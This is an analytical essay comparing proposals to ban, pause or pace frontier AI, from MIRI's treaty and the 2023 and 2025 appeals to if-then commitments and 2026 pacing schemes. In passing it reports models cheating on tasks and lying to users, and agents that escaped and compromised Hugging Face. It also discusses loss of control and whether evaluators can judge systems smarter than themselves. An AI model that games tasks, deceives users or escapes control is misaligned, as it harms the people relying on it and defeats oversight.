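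Yudkowsky and Soares argue in MIRI's book, in a passage Clymer quotes, that a human-level AI could not solve alignment and would admit this if it were honest. They say an AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such a system before alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues argue more cautiously that early systems might not solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones to help would bring more risk. They also note that the companies had not published detailed plans for using AI to solve alignment.

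A commenter on Clymer's post raises the further objection that the risk of failure accumulates along the chain of successors. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to about one half after 34 steps. The chain also has to start with an AI that people can trust, and nobody has shown that they can build one. Clymer answers that the checking gets better at every step, because more capable systems also put more work into it. If so, the chance of failure might shrink along the chain instead of staying at 2%.

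Research is also easier to hand over to AIs when people can check the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that experiments or formal proofs can test, and would use the results to help automate the rest. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely, but that it could plausibly fail.

MIRI's claim that helpful AI must already be dangerous looks too strong for the kind of work Carlsmith has in mind. By late 2026 AI was helping Anthropic improve its models on well-defined tasks, even though it was not smarter than humanity's geniuses. It is much less clear that AI can help with the hardest part of alignment, which is judging whether a system smarter than its examiners is trustworthy. If the examiners can't tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one, faster research may only give them false confidence.

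### MIRI's comparison of four courses

In May 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared four courses that the world might take. In an "off switch and halt", countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. The other courses are the American national project, a light-touch approach that leaves AI mostly to private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. MIRI published these ratings as the team's views, which the rest of the institute may not share:

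| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team rates the risk of misuse as high under light touch because it expects companies to release powerful models openly and spies to steal others. It thinks some weapons, especially biological ones, are easier to use than to defend against. The national project could keep such models out of terrorists' hands, but China might threaten war if it saw the United States trying to dominate the world. Threats of sabotage would slow AI down, so the team rates the risk of loss of control lower under that course than under light touch. Actual sabotage, however, could lead to war.

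The halt gets only a medium rating for the risk of a lasting bad regime, the same as light touch. The team worries that a government could abuse central control over computing power. It also lists the halt as hard to achieve and "not a complete strategy".

These ratings are judgments about how each course would go if the world followed it. The table has no separate row for a halt that countries sign and then secretly break, which might be more dangerous than the table suggests. It also doesn't separately rate several of the ban's closest rivals: a five-year pause, an immediate joint project and a negotiated slowdown. The comparison therefore supports a halt over racing much better than it supports MIRI's ban over other kinds of restraint.

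### Is a 10% risk enough?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book review*, is less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks they are probably right. Scher and colleagues' case for the ban requires less agreement, since they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is reason enough for it.

A 10% chance justifies drastic action, and so does Dalrymple's 5–8%. But MIRI has to show that a ban is better than pauses, deterrence and joint projects as well as the current race, and that is harder when the starting risk is lower.

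Suppose a five-year pause would halve the risk of extinction. Someone who put that risk at 90% without a pause would still put it at 45% with one, and would have good reason to demand a much longer halt. For someone who started at 10%, the pause would lower the risk to 5%. That is still terrible, but a longer ban could remove at most five more percentage points, and it would create other dangers, such as a war over a suspected violation or a government that abuses its new powers. The longer ban might still be worth it, but the 10% estimate alone isn't enough to decide that.

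Some of the premises hold up well even if racing ahead carries only a 10% chance of extinction. Better algorithms would still weaken a limit on compute, and the threshold for danger would be just as hard to find. The claim that decades are needed is less secure, because someone who puts the risk that low presumably thinks alignment will probably be manageable.

Leaders who put the risk at 10% would also be more tempted to cheat than leaders who share MIRI's estimate, because they would see a 90% chance of surviving and perhaps gaining enormous power. An agreement between leaders who believe the lower figure would therefore need stricter inspections.

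## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, organized both the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The letter proposed a halt with a minimum length, and the statement proposed one that would end only when certain conditions were met. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its proposal was too weak. Soares signed the statement, although it omits nearly all the detail in MIRI's proposed treaty.

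### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause had to be verifiable and include every key developer. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

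Under the pause, companies could have kept selling their existing models and doing most kinds of AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the target as models "larger than GPT-4", rather than more powerful ones. DeepSeek-R1 is more capable than GPT-4 but used less than half as much training compute, so a pause on more powerful models would have covered it but a pause on larger ones would not.

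The letter is also unclear about what happens after six months. Six months is a minimum, and the signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. But the letter doesn't make the end of the pause depend on finishing the safety rules. Past moratoriums have had different outcomes. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly soon, while Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of its complete exit from nuclear power.

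Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the pause letter at its launch. They included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810.

No general pause followed, and by 2025 developers had trained many more models on GPT-4's scale. Musk now runs his own AI company, xAI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a shorter text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask anyone to stop developing AI.

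The letter may also have hurt its own cause. Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was at first glad that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) called that reaction a mistake, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

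On 29 March 2023, the day the letter became public, Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, compared with the letter's minimum of six months.

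Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the compute that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He might have allowed AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped even that exception if it complicated matters.

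MIRI's model agreement is milder, since it keeps large clusters running under inspection and relies on research restrictions more than on a falling cap.

Both plans ultimately rely on force. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and to run some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied in a note two days later that he meant striking the data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted countries to announce this policy in advance, because he blamed both world wars partly on uncertainty about what would provoke a military response. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

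Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. In a later exchange about MIRI's turn from technical research to policy, he said he was still no great optimist about policy, but "there is just nothing else left".

### How a compute overhang builds up

A common objection to any pause is compute overhang, which builds up in three steps:

1. A pause stops large training runs, but chip companies keep improving their chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms.
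2. Developers could therefore train much better models each year, but are not allowed to.
3. When the pause ends, they use all the improvements at once. The next model is far ahead of the last, and nobody has had a chance to study the models that would normally have come between them.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, estimated the effect of better chips in 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Better algorithms would add much more at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume. The table shows how much further the same training budget would go at the end of a halt:

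| Length of halt | Better chips | Better algorithms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 243 times | about 970 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 59,000 times | about 945,000 times |

The jump that could have followed the six-month pause proposed in 2023 is not very alarming. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or roughly doubling every six months, even before counting better algorithms. A company that resumed training after the pause and used everything it had gained in the meantime would have advanced about as much as it normally would in half a year.

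Overhang is a much stronger objection to a halt that lasts for years than to a short one. The figures for five and ten years are probably too high, since algorithms may improve more slowly when nobody can test them in large training runs. Chip companies might also invest less if their biggest customers couldn't train new models. But even a small fraction of a 970-fold gain would be large.

One reply is that the jump only lets developers catch up. At worst, AI would end up roughly where it would have been without a halt, and safety researchers would have had several more years to prepare. Belrose answers that the jump itself is dangerous, and thinks nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, each system is only a little stronger than the last, so researchers can use the older, well-tested system to help check the new one.

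Governments could also end a halt gradually. If they doubled the legal limit on training every six months, a 16-fold overhang would take two years to use up and a 256-fold overhang would take four. Belrose doubts that governments would be so patient, because countries outside the halt would be catching up and companies would press for a quick reopening.

A third option is to stop the improvements that add to the overhang. The 2023 letter did not do this, but MIRI's proposed research restrictions would. If they worked perfectly, every figure in the table would stay close to 1, although the number of chips could still grow.

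Yudkowsky's falling cap would handle this worse. It would keep legal models from improving but would not restrict algorithm research, so the gap between what developers are allowed to train and what they are able to train might widen about 970-fold in five years.

More chips can also improve models that already exist. Belrose pointed out that language models do better when they have enough computing power to try several answers and check their own work. Cheaper chips could therefore make old models more capable during a halt. MIRI's agreement has the same problem because it lets people keep running existing models.

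### Belrose's other reasons to expect a pause to backfire

Belrose also expected a pause to damage alignment research, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. The field had worked under similar conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, later said its efforts had failed.

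Later events support only half of this argument. In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially better aligned than it was. By 2025, more capable models were cheating on tasks and lying to users despite their developers' best efforts. Researchers learned about these problems by studying the newer models, which fits Belrose's argument. But the problems also showed that GPT-4's good behavior was a poor guide to how its successors would behave, as MIRI would expect. The objection is weaker against a halt today, because researchers would have much stronger models to study than they would have had under the 2023 pause.

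Belrose also worried that research would move underground or abroad. Belrose thought a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries, so the researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. The 2023 letter called for all key actors to take part but had no way to make them.

MIRI's ban is meant to be global for this reason. Belrose objected to a global pause as well, because an authority strong enough to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny, a danger MIRI also acknowledges.

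### The 2025 statement

The institute's second appeal, published on 22 October 2025, is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories to the superintelligence statement on the first day. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

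The signatories of the 2025 statement are also a more varied group. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and five Nobel laureates. Others are the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence warning of 2023 but not this statement.

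Some people found a prohibition with conditions easier to support than a pause. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who fund AI risk research explain why they signed after holding back from earlier calls to pause AI.

The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95% includes people who are unsure or want only modest rules. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for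 the statement, but an organization campaigning for a prohibition paid for the poll, and it didn't measure opinion in China or any other country outside the United States.

### The two texts beside MIRI's ban

The statement asks for something larger than the letter did, but gives much less detail:

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | MIRI's model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt? | Laboratories stop at once | Not stated | Countries adopt the agreement |
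| What does it cover? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some research |
| What ends it? | At least six months pass | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No end date; the US and China must agree |
| What enforces it? | The laboratories' word, then governments | Not stated | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
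| What may people keep building? | Anything no more powerful than GPT-4 | Anything short of superintelligence | Small models, approved medium-sized ones, narrow applications |

The statement has no compute cap, research limits, fixed duration or enforcer, and it doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a developer may come. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement uses "most" tasks instead, a threshold that AI would cross sooner.

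These gaps let people who supported different policies sign the same statement. Mowshowitz, who signed, read it as forbidding only steps with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He noted that the statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a reasonable version would barely affect AI development in that time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures.

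Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the statement's prohibition into practice. Their version would forbid companies from training another GPT-4. The statement does not rule this out, but many signatories probably had something milder in mind, so their signatures are weak evidence of support for MIRI's limits. The gap between the two readings has narrowed since 2025, because forecasters now expect AI that can outdo the best human researchers much sooner. If the forecasters are right, even Mowshowitz's version would soon affect the leading companies.

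Soares signed anyway. Mowshowitz reports that Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people who nearly agree to fight over minor disagreements. Signing makes sense if the statement is a first step, because a politician who has never heard a respectable person oppose superintelligence is unlikely to read a fifteen-article treaty.

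The conditions for lifting the two bans partly overlap. MIRI also wants experts to agree that alignment methods work, but its suggested conditions do not include public consent, so the statement is more demanding in that respect. If researchers solved alignment and the public still didn't want superintelligence, the statement's prohibition would remain, while the American and Chinese governments could end MIRI's ban by themselves. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus or which countries' publics count.

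### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the statement sounds harmless only because it is vague, and that any version detailed enough to become law would be much less appealing to sign. He explained why in a late 2025 debate with Tegmark, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Ball's first reason was that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably cover useful AI too. He imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science, and is better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. A legislature that didn't know where to set the threshold might decide that the model two generations ahead was too frightening.

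His second reason has to do with the lifting condition:

1. Scientists can't establish that superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. Somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting.
2. Under a prohibition, only a specially approved group could legally do this.
3. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as a global cartel of governments.

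Ball considers this the worst route to superintelligence, because a body with essentially unchecked power would build it. He also doubts that countries would cooperate well enough to set up such a body. He therefore objects less to a permanent ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because his concern is the promise to build it once someone has shown that it is safe.

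The objection also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. When the debate's host asked Ball for his probability of doom, he said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and did not take the concept seriously. For someone who believed that figure, even a small chance of global tyranny would outweigh the danger of superintelligence, while someone who put the danger at 10%, a thousand times higher, would accept much more political risk to avoid it.

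### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, arguing that people can first make it widely known that they oppose a rush to superintelligence and work out specific plans afterward. He questioned whether a prohibition would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, was surprised that the lifting condition was what bothered Ball. He had assumed it was a compromise to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. Kokotajlo signed because he thought the statement was common sense, and he agreed that it was not a detailed policy.

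These replies are good reasons to sign a short statement, but they don't explain who would do the testing. Tegmark came closer to answering that. He first compared the statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labor" before calling for a ban. Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to put into practice.

In the debate, Tegmark said that a law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing the harms that society won't accept, such as an AI system helping terrorists make biological weapons or escaping human control. A company would then have to convince independent experts that its system was safe enough, as a drug company does with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ball replied that regulators approve aircraft engines and other parts against detailed technical standards, and don't ask manufacturers to prove that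 a plane will never crash. Tegmark accepted this, but said that companies could choose their own methods as long as they showed a low enough rate of failure.

This mostly answers Ball's point about definitions. It works less well against his point about testing, because drug companies make drugs and test them on people before the FDA approves them. An agency that worked the same way would control the sale of superintelligence but let companies build it first. That is too late if a system can escape during testing, and the statement calls for a prohibition on development. Tegmark could require approval before training begins, but the experts would then have to judge a system that nobody has built, which Ball says they cannot do.

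Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That would make the condition easier to meet. Researchers might meet it with theory, tests on weaker systems and better ways to inspect a model's workings, but they would still have to decide how much of that evidence applies to a system smarter than they are.

### Does the objection apply to MIRI's ban?

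The model agreement avoids Ball's problem with definitions because its inspectors count chips and operations and don't have to decide whether a model is superintelligent. But his worry about losing useful AI still fully applies, since the agreement would ban even a harmless general-purpose model that is very good at mathematics if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback.

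At first, the ban does better on testing. While it lasts, no approved group may build superintelligence, not even the agreement's own technical body. That body may test new AI models to decide whether the training limits are still low enough, and it keeps the details secret unless its director-general thinks releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. Ball would dislike a few officials having knowledge that nobody else has, but this gives them much less power than owning a superintelligence would.

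The problem Ball raises returns when governments want to end the ban. One of MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI, which is close to the institution Ball fears. By then, the United States and China would already have years of practice jointly controlling the world's large chip clusters. The ban therefore postpones the problem, perhaps by decades, but doesn't remove it. MIRI could avoid the problem entirely by making the ban permanent, but it doesn't want to give up superintelligence forever.

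Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence if nobody stops it, which might leave between one and ten people in control with very little public oversight. Ball puts more trust in competition between companies. He has a point if several of them stay about level, because each would limit what the others could do. But if automated AI research lets one company pull far ahead, competition would also end in a monopoly, and no foreign inspectors would be monitoring it.

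## Halts that begin only when a danger sign appears

Ball fears that a ban would deprive people of useful AI to prevent a danger that may be remote. If-then commitments would avoid most of that loss, because developers could keep working freely until a specified dangerous capability appeared. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Through his wife, Anthropic's president, he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

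### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to a terrorist. It has four parts:

1. **A capability threshold.** A model crosses it if, with the model's advice, someone without expertise would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10%, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months.
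2. **A test.** The developer checks how close each new model is to the threshold.
3. **A required safeguard.** Even determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal its weights.
4. **A duty to stop.** A developer without these safeguards may not release the model, or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development as soon as a model came near the threshold.

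Only the fourth part produces a halt. A developer whose safeguards are always ready could cross every threshold without stopping. The halt ends when the safeguard works. This condition is more definite than MIRI's conditions for ending its ban, although somebody still has to judge whether the safeguard is good enough.

The test is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to make the weapon in a laboratory, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the results, but nobody can do this safely. Researchers could use a harmless germ that is about as hard to work with, but this is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't help a novice make the weapon, but one that does well may still be far from the threshold. Karnofsky therefore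 recommends making the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest the threshold is near.

Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve thresholds of their own.

### The surgical pause

A "surgical pause" would delay the whole halt until just before AI becomes dangerous. Its supporters reason that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so an extra month is more useful later. They also assume that a developer can stop only for as long as its lead over less careful rivals, so the best pause would last almost as long as that lead.

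Scher and colleagues estimated that American companies were six months ahead of China. With that lead, they could stop for a little under six months, or perhaps a couple of years if China stopped too. The idea is attractive because a single leading company could in principle do this without a treaty or a law.

A surgical pause requires knowing the distance to the danger point and the size of the lead, however, and nobody knows either. Suppose a company plans to stop three months before the danger point but has placed that point four months too late. It will build the dangerous model a month before its planned pause. If the company instead stops much too early, it may use up its lead and have to resume before it reaches the danger point. Supporters recommend caution about both numbers, but that means stopping earlier, in case the danger point is close, and for less time, in case the lead is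 small. A cautious surgical pause therefore starts to look like the short, immediate pause it was supposed to improve on.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

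OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas of risk. With its safeguards taken into account, OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower, and would keep developing only those rated high or lower. Google DeepMind was less definite. It would decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability needed. If those safeguards weren't ready in time, it would either put work on hold or take other measures, such as improving its early-warning tests. By September 2024, sixteen companies had said they would publish similar frameworks.

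Karnofsky hoped that companies would learn what worked by making voluntary promises, and that regulators would then turn the best ones into law. Some of this happened. GovAI credits the company frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause. An if-then commitment should work this way, and the burden in this case was moderate.

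The promises also had exceptions for competition. Karnofsky had suggested an "escape clause" that would let a company stop following its commitments if a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

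On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic had removed its earlier commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

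Anthropic cited the race problem, arguing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive quoted by Semafor said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic could still pause, but according to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical article on the change, it would now do so only if its leaders decided both that it was leading the race and that the danger had become "material". The first condition has some logic, because only the leader can pause for a while without falling behind. But if two companies are roughly level, each can believe that the other is ahead, and then neither has to stop.

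Anthropic could revise its policy, so the old promise was never binding. Still, it lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic withdrew it while AI was advancing quickly, when such a promise was most likely to matter. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that in the long run, voluntary commitments would not keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

The stops in 2026 mostly had other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found it had similar capabilities. These were loosely capability triggers, but the government decided when they applied, and they restricted access to finished models.

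Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a third case, in which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its escaped agents compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That halt followed damage to another company, the kind of event an if-then commitment should prevent.

### The 2026 proposals to "pace" AI

By summer 2026 many AI company employees wanted a slowdown that no company would have to make alone. Their open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and noted that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one.

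The letter sets no trigger, ceiling or end date, and "pacing" can mean several things. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a given level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that the idea was popular but "no one knows what that means". Two more specific versions appeared at the end of that month.

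#### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

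The most concrete proposal is a speed limit on automated AI research. A company that finishes a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much time this would buy:

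| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the estimates would have to be badly wrong for a halt to gain that much time.

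The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed to 85. Lifland calls the waiting period promising and recommends a longer one, but also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

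#### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that all the leading companies would share these limits. Before passing one, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

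OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss.

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 for the first piece of a two-piece text and 1/8 for the second, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. It would get the same perplexity by choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

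Better algorithms make the limits on training compute in MIRI's ban less effective. A limit on perplexity could catch these improvements, because a model's perplexity falls when a better algorithm makes it stronger. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

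Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which happens after perplexity is measured. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

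Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on the size of this gap. It studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as they did among the leading open models, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If the same held elsewhere, a gain that now takes one year would take about 1.9 years under a fixed perplexity limit. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies that couldn't lower perplexity would put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

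MIRI's ban has a separate limit for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so it covers the stage that perplexity misses. A law could combine the two measures. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that broke it.

The main proposals answer the five questions as follows:

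| | If-then commitment | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's perplexity limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt? | Tests show a dangerous capability and the safeguard is missing | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | A model reaches the limit |
| What does it cover? | Releasing, storing or further developing such models | Using the new model to improve future ones | Building models beyond the limit |
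| What ends it? | The safeguard works | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides | The company shows that it has enough safeguards |
| What enforces it? | The company's word, or a regulator | A proposed US law | Not stated |
| What may people keep building? | Everything below the threshold, and more with safeguards | New models, with help from older ones | Models within the limit |

### Why wait for a trigger?

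The best argument for a trigger is that it sacrifices little if the danger is far away. If the first catastrophically dangerous model is 15 years off, MIRI's ban would hold back more capable general-purpose AI for 15 years before it prevented anything. An if-then commitment would require little more than regular testing during those years.

A trigger can also attract support from people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming soon. Karnofsky points out that someone who expects it soon can back a commitment because it will lead to safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such AI will never arrive can back the same text and expect it to require only some tests. They don't have to agree first, whereas MIRI needs governments to accept that the danger is serious enough to act on now.

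Shorter timelines weaken the cost argument for waiting. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a trigger set at that level would delay the halt by only about a year, and governments would avoid its costs only for that year.

MIRI mainly replies that nobody knows where the threshold is and that stopping gets harder once a dangerous model exists. A 2024 treaty proposal shows how hard the first problem is. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* calls for an international halt when AI gets too close to the point where humans lose control of it, but leaves national AI safety institutes to decide when that is. One reader objected that the proposal promised a solution while leaving its crucial details to someone else.

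Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, which prefers an early slowdown, also argues that waiting for a trigger is risky even if the threshold is known. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026) compares it to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. For AI, braking includes negotiating with other countries, which is hard to finish at the last minute. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, since unlike a company that stops now, it has given nothing up. And spies could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before the company has crossed any threshold.

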